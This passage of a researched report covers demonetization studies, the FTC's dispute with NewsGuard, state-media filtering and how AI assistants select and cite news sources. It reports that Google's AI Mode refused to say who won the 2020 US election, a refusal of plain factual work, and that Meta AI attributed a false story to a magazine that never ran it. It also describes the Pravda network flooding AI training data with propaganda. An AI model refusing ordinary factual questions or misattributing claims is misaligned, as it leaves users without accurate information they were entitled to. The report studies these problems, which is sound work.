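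Dunna, Keith and colleagues (2022), in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*, conducted a large audit of YouTube's demonetization algorithms. They found that YouTube seldom demonetized a video after it became public, and that its decisions were related to the channel's size and, in ways they couldn't explain, to the video's topic. Demonetization seemed to severely slow the growth of smaller channels. This is the best sign in these studies of an effect on audiences, but the audit covered YouTube channels in general, so the small channels that suffered were not necessarily misleading anyone.

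There is no comparable sign that output fell. Hua and colleagues studied 71 million videos from about 136,000 English-language channels with at least 10,000 subscribers each. At least once, 61% of the channels had linked to an outside source of income. The share linking to donation services rose from 2.7% in 2008 to around 20% in 2018. Channels published 43% more videos on average in the year after they first linked to any outside source of income.

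The extra income may have paid for the extra videos. It is equally plausible that creators decided to make videos full-time and therefore both opened Patreon accounts and published more. Hua and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other. The 43% figure also comes from channels of every kind, most of which YouTube had presumably not penalised.

The researchers used earlier lists of 479 far-right and anti-feminist channels to represent channels at greater risk of demonetization. These channels were more likely than similar ones to use outside sources of income. They also linked to such sources more often and used more kinds of them. They relied more on cryptocurrency and on subscription services, including SubscribeStar and Hatreon. The researchers counted links, not payments, so they could not tell how much of any lost advertising income these sources replaced. They also didn't know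 which channels YouTube had demonetized, so some channels may have started asking for donations before they lost any ads.

Still, these channels are well placed to survive without ads. Donations depend less than ad revenue on the size of an audience and more on its devotion, and Chen and colleagues found that most viewing of extremist channels came from subscribers. Hua and colleagues point out that donations might free creators to make better videos or encourage them to be more divisive. If donations encourage divisiveness, demonetization could make a channel's videos more divisive without reducing their number.

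### Meta's payments to repeat offenders

Demonetization can also fail because the platform keeps paying. Meta forbids payments for content that its fact-checkers have rated "false", and warns that accounts that repeatedly post such content may lose the ability to earn money at all. *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) examines how Meta has enforced these rules. What To Fix, a non-profit that campaigns on how social media companies pay creators, worked on it with Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checking organisation and Meta partner. They took 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025, and compared the dates of the pages' "false" ratings with an archive of Meta's disclosures about which pages were in its payment programmes.

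Only 51 of the 290 pages had ever joined a programme. Among those, the researchers found no consistent relationship between the number of "false" ratings and Meta's restrictions. Some pages received as many as 30 "false" ratings during a single contract. In several cases, Meta seems to have stopped a page's payments from one programme while the page could still earn from another.

Of the pages that lost access to payments, 84% regained it. More than half of the restrictions ended within a month, some after only two days. Several pages regained access even though Raskrinkavanje had not lifted its ratings. Meta also invited nine repeat offenders, including the page that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked most often (464 times), to join its newer, invitation-only payment programme.

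The 84% describes at most 43 pages, since no more than 51 could have lost access. The other 239 pages may never have applied for payments, or Meta may have turned them down, so the study cannot show how often Meta's screening works. What To Fix also could not see ratings from Meta's other fact-checkers, or whether Meta had let some of Raskrinkavanje's ratings expire. A page that seems to have returned too early may have met Meta's own conditions, in which case the problem would be the conditions rather than the enforcement. Meta did not answer the researchers' questions, and Desmarais reports in *Banned but still paid* that it did not immediately reply to Euronews either.

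Meta may enforce its rules better in countries that get more of its attention than Bosnia does. The study also doesn't report how much money the pages earned or whether they published less when payments stopped. It is good evidence that Meta applied its rules erratically to these pages, but it cannot show what consistent demonetization would achieve. In the United States, Meta no longer has fact-checkers' ratings to enforce.

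### Advertisers who don't know where their ads appear

On the open web, advertisers and their agencies decide whether to pay a site, but they often don't know they are paying it. According to NewsGuard, *Companies Inadvertently Fund Online Misinformation Despite Consumer Backlash* (Ahmad et al., 2024) found that 67% of top brands unintentionally advertise on sites with misinformation. In 2021 NewsGuard and Comscore, an audience-measurement company, estimated that $2.6 billion of advertising a year reached untrustworthy sites this way. NewsGuard sells a service that helps advertisers avoid such sites, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

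If most of this spending is accidental, an advertiser may not need much persuading to stop. The consumer backlash mentioned in the title of Ahmad and colleagues' study would give it a commercial reason to stop, whatever its competitors do. That matters for the legal dispute in the United States, because a company that avoids a website for its own reasons is in a very different position from competitors who agree to avoid it together.

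### The investigation into advertising boycotts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, has been investigating whether advertisers and agencies made such agreements. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump appointed in January 2025, explains the theory in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. Advertisers or agencies may have coordinated where their ads appeared by unlawfully agreeing to use shared lists of publishers that are not "brand safe". In that case the list would be a tool of the boycott, even if its author had compiled it honestly.

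On 20 May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over documents going back to its founding in 2018, including its rating methods, finances and customers' names. At least sixteen other organisations received similar demands, among them advertising agencies, trade associations and advocacy groups.

A month later the FTC approved a merger between Omnicom and Interpublic, which together became the world's largest advertising agency group. As a condition, the FTC barred Omnicom from agreeing with outside organisations to steer advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, objected that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard. In September 2025 the FTC expanded its definition of these viewpoints to include opinions about whether a publisher's news is true or follows journalistic standards.

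The second version covers NewsGuard's business almost exactly, since its scores measure accuracy and journalistic practice. NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026.

### What each side argues

NewsGuard argues that its ratings are journalism and that the FTC is violating the First Amendment by punishing it for them. Much of its evidence comes from Ferguson's statements. In November 2024, before he became chairman, he accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. In April 2025 he said that the government's investigative tools were "expensive when applied to you even if we don't win".

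NewsGuard denies political bias and points out that it scores Fox News above the liberal channel MSNBC. It also says that even a biased rater would have the same constitutional protection. It says it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools, which it considers too small a share to justify a competition investigation. It reports that its legal costs had reached nearly 30% of its revenue from brand-safety services by February 2026, and that a long-standing client had declined to renew its contract because of "recent developments".

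In March 2026 the FTC refused to withdraw its demand for documents. Ferguson wrote that his remarks had set out enforcement priorities, and that organisations that had published nothing like NewsGuard's ratings had also received demands. He described legal costs as a normal part of any investigation and noted that this one had not changed what NewsGuard said. FTC staff had also narrowed the demand in January. He argued that the Omnicom merger would make collusion easier, and that the condition placed on it applied to every brand-safety organisation and did not name NewsGuard.

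NewsGuard's small market share is a weaker defence than it seems, because if several large agencies agreed to boycott every site below a certain score, the harm would depend on the agencies' size, not NewsGuard's revenue. To make that case, the FTC would need evidence that the agencies had agreed.

The Omnicom condition is harder to defend as a remedy for collusion because it restricts contracts between one agency group and an outside rater even when no competitor is involved. The FTC argues that a more concentrated industry needs stronger precautions. That could justify a ban on sharing lists with rival agencies, but it explains less well why the FTC singled out judgements about accuracy and journalistic standards. The change made after Newsmax objected supports NewsGuard's suspicion that its ratings were the target.

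### The courts so far

In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, they may no longer direct clients' money based on a publisher's accuracy or journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks them to. The FTC called these terms "materially identical" to Omnicom's. An agency therefore can't avoid low-rated sites by default. Most advertisers would have to think of asking for this themselves, and they seem unlikely to if most don't know where their ads appear.

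The FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's documents, saying the settlement had made the investigation unnecessary (Washington Times, 2026). NewsGuard replied that the settlement made matters worse, because more agencies now had a reason not to buy its ratings.

Judge Dabney Friedrich nevertheless refused to issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the FTC while the case continues. A NewsGuard lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge had found no proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge left NewsGuard free to ask again. If the lawyer's account is right, her decision did not settle whether the FTC had violated the First Amendment.

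Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that received an FTC demand on the same day as NewsGuard, had more success in court. In August 2025 another judge in Washington, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the demand after finding that Media Matters could probably prove retaliation. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reported that an appeals panel left the block in place by two votes to one. The FTC moved to drop its appeal in April 2026, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. One difference, which Ferguson stressed, is that Media Matters could name a particular article it believed had provoked the FTC. NewsGuard, which publishes ratings continuously, did not identify a particular rating that had provoked the agency.

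NewsGuard appealed Friedrich's decision. MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports that NewsGuard argued in June 2026 that the financial burden of the investigation had restricted its speech. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges at the October hearing questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what kind of harm the investigation and the Omnicom order had caused. With the demand for documents gone, NewsGuard's best evidence of continuing harm is probably the business it has lost. In early December 2026, Friedrich's refusal was still the latest reported ruling.

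### When an assistant's choices move money

An AI assistant affects publishers' income even if its developer makes no decisions about money. A cited page may gain visitors and advertising revenue, and some developers pay publishers to license their articles. A source that the assistant leaves out can lose both kinds of income. The YouTube studies suggest that a contested source with loyal donors will probably keep publishing, while a small site that depends on new visitors could suffer badly, whether or not its articles are accurate.

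The FTC's theory also gives developers a reason to choose sources independently. Competing developers that agreed on a common block list would look more like the alleged advertising boycott than one developer that applied its own published criteria. Buying ratings from an outside company is not in itself an agreement among competitors, but the agency orders restrict that too. If a developer relies on a single rater, a regulator could make that rater a liability even if its ratings are sound.

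## State media: labels on Twitter, the EU ban on RT and Sputnik, and chatbots that cite them

State media are tempting to filter because it is usually easier to establish who controls a news outlet than how accurate it is. Twitter began labelling and demoting state outlets in 2020, and the European Union banned two Russian ones, RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik, in 2022. AI assistants now find the same outlets when they search for news about a war.

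### Twitter's labels and the demotion behind them

In August 2020 Twitter began adding the label "state-affiliated media" to the accounts of outlets under government editorial control. It also stopped recommending those accounts and their tweets. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese journalism, compared 33 Chinese accounts in the 50 days before and after the change. Likes and shares per tweet fell by more than 20% for the three largest: the broadcaster CGTN, the news agency Xinhua and the People's Daily. *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (2023) analysed 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts and found that sharing fell at once and stayed lower, particularly for political content.

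Twitter introduced the label and the demotion together, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects, as China Media Project acknowledges. The label was also crude, since it put Caixin, a magazine that had questioned the official Covid death toll in Wuhan, in the same category as the Communist Party's own newspaper.

*State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* describes an experiment that tested the label without the demotion. In May 2022, 2,555 Americans rated the accuracy of tweets on a scale from 1 to 4. False claims averaged 1.92 with no label, 1.96 with a state-media label and 1.73 with a fact-check label. Most participants did not notice the small, grey state-media label. Depending on the version, 15% to 31% correctly recalled it, compared with 52% for the fact-check label. The wording may also have limited its effect, since a third of participants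 had said beforehand that they trusted state-affiliated media at least moderately.

This makes demotion the likelier cause of the drop in 2020 but doesn't prove it, because the experiment measured belief, and someone may believe a Xinhua tweet but not want to share it. The paper also cites a study in which Facebook's labels reduced engagement among users who noticed them. In March 2022, according to China Media Project (2022), Twitter added a more noticeable orange warning to tweets that linked to Chinese outlets and a pop-up for users who tried to like or retweet them. But it also made those tweets less visible, so the effects of the warnings and the demotion were again mixed together.

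DFRLab's *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023) estimates that Twitter stopped demoting state media around 29 March 2023, about three weeks before it removed their labels. DFRLab examined 42 accounts belonging to RT, CGTN and Iran's Press TV. Several had been losing followers for months and began gaining them in the last days of March, while still labelled. RT's Arabic account, the company's largest, began growing on 28 March. Other accounts kept shrinking, and DFRLab found no clear pattern in which ones recovered. Still, accounts run by three different governments are unlikely to have recovered in the same week by coincidence.

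*X's Unchecked Propaganda* (Sadeghi, Brewster and Wang, 2023), a NewsGuard report, compared engagement in the 90 days before and after Twitter removed the labels. Likes and reposts for 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts rose by 70%, from 2.93 million to 4.98 million, although the accounts posted about as often as before. RT accounted for more than half of the increase, and engagement with the other 11 accounts rose by roughly 50%.

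The report's headline attributes the 70% to the removal of the labels, but Twitter had already stopped demoting the accounts three weeks before the "before" period ended. Nine of the 12 accounts also seem to have benefited from a paid subscription that gives posts priority, and the report had no comparison group. Since so few people noticed the labels in the experiment, removing them probably explains little of the 70%.

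### How the EU ban worked

The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik took effect on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It covered television, satellite, cable, internet providers and social media, and the EU's General Court upheld it that July as a proportionate restriction. The European Commission told Google that the ban also applied to search results.

Services applied the EU ban differently. Twitter hid RT's and Sputnik's accounts only from users in the EU. It located users by signals such as IP addresses and phone masts. Telegram also blocked the outlets' channels for Europeans. Facebook's enforcement was less consistent, and users could still post links to the banned sites.

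Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, measured what happened to pro-Russian posts on Twitter. They collected 677,780 tweets about the war from 146,633 users in five EU countries, and in Britain and Switzerland, where Twitter had not yet blocked RT and Sputnik. They used a language model to classify the tweets as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian.

The researchers paid special attention to "connected" users, who had interacted with RT or Sputnik before the ban or with someone who had. If the ban worked by cutting off the outlets' material, these users should have reacted most. The estimate for them is a triple difference:

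Effect = (change for connected EU users − change for other EU users) − (change for connected non-EU users − change for other non-EU users)

The first bracket removes anything that affected all EU users alike, such as the arrival of refugees. The second removes anything that affected RT's circle everywhere, such as news from the front. The other estimates compare EU users with non-EU users. The intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

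| EU users | Posts counted | Change after the ban | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to RT or Sputnik | All pro-Russian posts | −21.7% | −32% to −10% |
| Everyone | All pro-Russian posts | −13.6% | −19% to −8% |
| Everyone | Pro-Russian posts that don't cite the outlets | −13.1% | −18% to −7% |
| The few who cited the outlets | Pro-Russian posts that cite them | −68% | −84% to −35% |
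| Frequent pro-Russian posters | All pro-Russian posts | −14.5% | −26% to −1% |

Only 356 users posted anything that cited the outlets, so nearly all of the overall decline came from posts that didn't cite them. Caesmann and colleagues think that RT and Sputnik had been setting the agenda by supplying stories and signalling which arguments the Kremlin approved of. As evidence, they report that the share of EU users' tweets on the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17%. Fear is another possible explanation. The decline among pro-Russian posters was concentrated in those who were both very active and very popular, who may have worried that they would be next.

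The result for connected users depends heavily on France. When France is excluded, the estimated fall shrinks to about 10% and is no longer statistically significant. RT and Sputnik may also have focused more on countries where they were still available, which would have raised pro-Russian posting in the comparison group and exaggerated the ban's effect.

### How long the effect lasted and who filled the gap

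The study covers only two weeks after the ban because Britain introduced its own ban on 18 March, which ended the comparison. The effect for connected users persisted on most days in those two weeks. Twitter later closed the free data access that researchers had relied on.

An earlier version of the same study (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) reported instead that the effect faded within days and that the most active pro-Russian users may have posted more to make up for the loss. That version scored how far each tweet leaned towards Russian or Ukrainian government language, used only English tweets and drew on a different sample. The newer version has better data and a more demanding design, and it finds no sign that other users, or the Russian state news agency TASS, filled the gap. But because the finding reversed between drafts, it is weak evidence about how long a ban works.

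Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij (2024), in *Blocking the information war?*, followed 492 public Facebook groups, mostly far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy-minded, for three months before and three months after the EU ban. Sharing of RT and Sputnik collapsed and stayed low. Links to other pro-Russian sites did not replace them.

There was some movement towards Telegram. Among the 50 Telegram channels that the groups shared most, the number spreading pro-Russian claims about the war rose from 7 to 14. Because the war had begun only a week before the ban and the study had no comparison groups outside the EU, it is unclear which of the two caused the rise. According to the study's results section, the total number of links to alternative platforms did not increase, although its abstract states that it did.

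RT also published instructions for getting around the ban and ran a mirror, a copy of its English-language site at an address that spells "rtnews" backwards. Santos Okholm and colleagues counted links to the mirrors they knew of as links to RT, so the collapse was not just a switch to those mirrors. They may have missed others, and they could not see people who visited a mirror directly. In the exposure formula, substitution (s) looks small within Facebook, but nobody has measured it across the internet.

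The ban may have done the EU a little political harm. In July 2025, Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy and reminded half of them, chosen at random, about the ban. That half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media 0.09 standard deviations lower than the others did, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

### The Pravda network: flooding or data voids

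A ban on named outlets is harder to apply to the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The network had more than 190 sites when a French government agency exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, says that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into AI training data rather than to attract human readers. The paper also cites a NewsGuard audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

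On this account, the Pravda network floods training data with a claim, and a model trained on thousands of copies learns to repeat it. The rival explanation is a data void, in which the network's pages may be almost the only ones an assistant's search finds on an obscure rumour. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov and colleagues favoured the data void explanation. In their small audit, chatbots cited Pravda sites in 8% of answers and repeated disinformation in 5%.

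Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has found evidence that fits both explanations, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as the data-void explanation predicts. Answers also improved when fact-checks entered a model's training data, so training matters too.

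Some cases fit neither explanation well. When researchers asked Claude for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, it cited Pravda even though better sources were available from the many news organisations that report on casualties.

TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from their training data. This protects against attempts to flood the training data, but an assistant built on the model could still open the same pages in a live search. A block list for searches would stop that until the network registered new web addresses.

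### How often assistants cite state media

Chatbots still cited the outlets after the EU banned them. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that the institute attributed to the Russian state, and slanted questions produced more of these citations than neutral ones.

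*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), is a Washington think tank that favours a tough line on Russia, China and Iran. In October and November 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and 57% of the answers cited "state-aligned propaganda".

Much of that figure depends on Al Jazeera, the most cited outlet in the category. FDD includes it because Qatar's government provides most of its funding and members of the ruling family run it. Many journalists would object to grouping Al Jazeera with Pravda. The figures for Russian and Chinese outlets are lower. Pravda and TASS appeared in answers to 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine, and China Daily in answers to 20% of questions about Taiwan. Two thirds of the questions were deliberately slanted, and every prompt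 ended with an instruction to cite sources, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users see such links.

### Citing a source and endorsing it

Counting citations shows which sites an assistant sends readers to, but not what it tells them. An assistant may cite TASS to report what the Russian government claims, to support an undisputed date or to back up a falsehood, and each use counts as one citation. FDD found that answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited. It considers this a danger because readers who click through to check an answer will land on the more extreme page.

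In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard instead judged chatbots' answers to questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since the previous December. They asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each story. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots correctly rebutted the false stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rebutted the one about the monastery.

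Chatbots also failed completely less often than search engines. NPR counted a search as a complete failure only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. This standard was generous to search, since a page with one good link among several bad ones passed, even though the user still had to pick the right one. On the other hand, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links. Google's summaries rebutted most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to rebut most.

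In most cases, AI answers cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. The chatbots therefore did better than search engines mainly because of what they wrote about the claims. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, for instance, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. A filter that removed every such source might have removed the evidence for that warning.

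Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its unsuccessful answers than in its successful ones. The sites may have made the answers worse, or obscure stories may have led to both the bad sources and the bad answers. An assistant can also repeat propaganda but credit it to another source. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a fake video that pro-Russian sites had spread. Meta AI didn't mention doubts about the story until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

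Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. The questions were also all in English, and NewsGuard had already investigated every story, so corrections may have been online for the chatbots to find. A false story in its first few hours, or in a language with few fact-checkers, would be a harder test.

### When the state sets the filter

Governments can influence assistants even when the assistants don't cite their outlets. In a *Nature* study described by NPR, models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls its press also shapes much of the text from which models learn the country's language.

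China also regulates the answers directly. Since 2023 it has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should keep a list of test questions that the model should refuse, and check that it refuses at least 95% of them. They should also keep a list of questions that it should answer, and check that it refuses no more than 5% of those. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, declines to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

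Although the EU named the outlets it banned, and RT could challenge the decision in court, users of a Chinese chatbot have no list of forbidden subjects. If the chatbot refuses to answer, they can tell that something is missing, but they can't distinguish a favourable answer based on censored sources from any other answer.

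## How AI assistants choose sources, and what being left out costs

An AI assistant can leave out a source that no one decided to exclude, and users normally see only the sources the assistant cites.

### From question to citation

The process has five steps, and different parties can filter at each one.

| Step | Who can filter | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the searches | The model, its developer, the user | The search terms, on some services |
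| Receiving ranked pages | The search provider, the developer, publishers that block crawlers | Rarely the full list |
| Choosing pages to read | The model, its developer | The pages opened, on some services |
| Composing the answer | The model, its developer | The answer, but not the reasons for it |
| Choosing citations | The model, its developer | The links |

The model first turns the user's question into searches. A question about the cancer diet could become a search for clinical trials or for the diet's brand name, which would bring up very different pages. Users influence the searches through their wording and, on some services, through past conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT's memory of the user changed how it cited government websites.

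AI assistants sometimes answer without showing any sources. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI search services and to Google and Bing. Grok cited no website in 82% of its responses and Gemini cited none in 38%. The researchers suggest that these services rely more on what the model learned in training, or have stricter rules about which links to show.

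When the model does search, a search provider returns a ranked list of pages. The provider may be a separate company from the assistant's developer, and its demotions then carry over to the assistant. The developer can add other filters, such as a block list. Publishers can also remove themselves by blocking crawlers, the software that collects web pages for search engines and AI systems. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. An assistant that treated every site alike could therefore still have a worse selection of sources than the web as a whole offers.

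The model then picks pages to open. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the pages that AI services cited were easier to read on average than those in ordinary search results, although the two groups overlapped heavily. A model might therefore choose a simple summary, even a partisan one, over the dense official report it summarizes. Rank seems to matter too. When a site that an AI service cited also appeared in the ordinary results for the same query, it was most often in first place. As with human searchers, this could be because of the position itself or because the best pages are at the top.

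While composing the answer, the model can ignore pages it has opened, and the developer can stop it from answering. In late October 2026, AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine, would not tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election. Google's Gemini app named Joe Biden, as did AI Mode in several other countries (Molloy, 2026, *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*). Google called the refusal a technical gap. Many sources report who won, so the cause must lie in Google's own systems, but nobody outside the company can check whether the refusal was a fault or a precaution before the midterms.

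The last step determines who gets credit. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025 and studied its AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary results. Summaries about Covid-19 showed their sources 50% of the time, compared with 92% for other subjects. The links may also be a poor guide to what shaped the answer. A 2025 audit cited in the paper found that between 50% and 90% of the statements in AI answers were not fully supported by their sources.

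Most audits count only the links that users see, as Zhang and colleagues say of their own, so they can't distinguish sources that rarely come up in searches from sources that come up but are rarely cited. Suppose an assistant cites each of two newspapers in 10% of its answers. One might come up in every search but seldom contain information the assistant can use, while the other might rarely come up but be cited whenever it does. A better search ranking would help only the second newspaper.

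### Five models and 35 Senate races

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) followed more of the process by recording AI models' searches and sources as well as their answers. Every day for the 18 days ending on 3 November 2026, they asked five models the same simple question about each of that year's 35 US Senate races. They collected more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model, race and day. The question was open-ended, so each model had to decide whether a voter needed voting instructions, the candidates' positions or the latest polls.

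Four of the models compare as follows:

| Model | What it searched for | News outlet it used most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | Associated Press |
| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, candidates' positions in 6% | Yahoo |
| Gemini | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | PBS |
| Grok | Candidates, issues and how to vote | New York Times |

About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own sites. Claude almost never cited either kind of site. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

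Campaign sites may be absent from Claude's answers because it seldom searches for candidates' positions, and so seldom receives campaign pages, rather than because of any judgement about the sites. A candidate whose site is missing could therefore be mistaken in thinking that Claude rejected it.

When two models got the same question on the same day, they usually had less than 10% of their sources in common. Some of that variation may be chance, since even a single model can find different pages each time it searches. But there is other evidence that the company behind a model matters. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,000 citations from 12 models that members of the public compared on a testing site between March and May 2025. On a scale where 1 means two models cite the same news outlets in the same proportions, pairs of models from the same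 company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58.

A source that one company's assistant ignores may therefore do well in another's. This limits the damage any one developer's mistakes can do, but it doesn't help people who use only one assistant.

A preferred outlet is also a crude summary of what a model reads. Yahoo republishes other organisations' articles, so a count by website can hide who did the reporting. A model's sources can also vary with the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the research studio Convovo told two models to name the one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative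 campaign group, in 23%. That is compatible with the New York Times being Grok's preferred news outlet, because voter guides and campaign groups aren't news outlets. But someone who knew only about that preference would get the wrong idea of where Grok's voting advice came from.

OpenAI, whose GPT model was the other one in the study, objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and that the results did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The same objection could apply to any audit done through a developer interface.

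### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Local races are a hard test of source selection because few outlets cover them. Political groups have set up websites that look like independent local newspapers, and journalists call these sites "pink slime". In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of how often chatbots cite them. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results. NewsGuard's analysts chose 12 of these sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one pink slime site, and only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. In 7.7% of answers, pink slime sites were the only sources named in the text.

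The rate ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 answers), but each chatbot gave only 24 answers. Copilot (54.2%) and Claude (50%) differ by a single answer, which is too small a difference to justify ranking the chatbots in the middle of the table.

The 48.2% figure does not describe election questions in general either, because NewsGuard chose subjects it knew the sites had covered. The audit is a fair test of an assistant's judgement when pink slime is available, but a poor estimate of how often voters see these sites. NewsGuard also sells ratings that warn people about unreliable sources, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out.

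The search provider or the developer can apparently keep some of these sites out. A month later, NPR tested another group of sites, each promoting one Democrat in a close House race. ChatGPT cited them in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. Google's protection is incomplete, though, since Gemini cited pink slime in 41.7% of its answers to NewsGuard.

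### Are AI sources more concentrated than search results?

Audits disagree about whether AI assistants send attention to fewer sites than ordinary search does, partly because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues found that AI services spread their citations slightly more evenly across websites than Google and Bing did, although the difference was statistically clear for only some of the AI services. Of the websites in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% in both AI answers and ordinary search results.

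The AI services gave an average of 4.3 links per response, compared with 10.3 for ordinary search, so an individual reader doesn't necessarily see a wider range of sources. If an assistant gives a thousand people four links each, the combined list can be long and varied even though each person has fewer to choose from.

News citations are more concentrated. Yang found that the top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. The top 20 received 31.9% of Google's news citations and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Licensing deals between developers and publishers could explain some of these preferences, but Yang's data cannot show whether they do.

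The findings on small websites conflict more directly. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most visited websites more often than ordinary Google results did, and to less visited ones less often. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, most AI services tended to cite less popular sites. The median site cited by Google's AI Mode ranked 1,809th in traffic, compared with 746th for ordinary Google results. AI Mode and AI Overviews are different products, and the two teams used different queries, one drawing heavily on trending topics and the other mixing general questions with subjects such as shopping and Covid-19. A small publisher can't conclude from either study that AI search as a whole will help or harm it.

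### Why credibility and leaning scores disagree

Auditors judge the quality of sources by looking up each site in an outside body's ratings, and the results depend heavily on a few websites. Zhang and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sites, and converted its credibility scores to a scale from −10 to 10. Gemini scored lowest and Bing highest. Wikipedia, which scores only −0.9, supplied 41% of Gemini's rated citations. Bing came first mainly because 28% of its rated results came from bing.com, which scores 6.3, and another 9% from cambridge.org, which scores 8.3. Someone who trusts Wikipedia more than Bing's own pages could reasonably reverse the ranking.

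The AI services in that study were no more credible overall than ordinary search. Aral and colleagues, using the same rater, found that AI Overviews cited more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary Google results did. Yang's results look better, with 89.7% to 96.2% of news citations going to high-quality outlets, depending on the company. But Yang had no ordinary search results for comparison, and news made up only 9% of all citations.

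Ratings of whole websites also miss some problems with individual pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four assistants 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through software that detects AI-written text. The software flagged about 16% of the pages. It makes mistakes, and AI-written text isn't necessarily wrong, but an assistant that relies on such text may be repeating another model's errors as if they were independent evidence.

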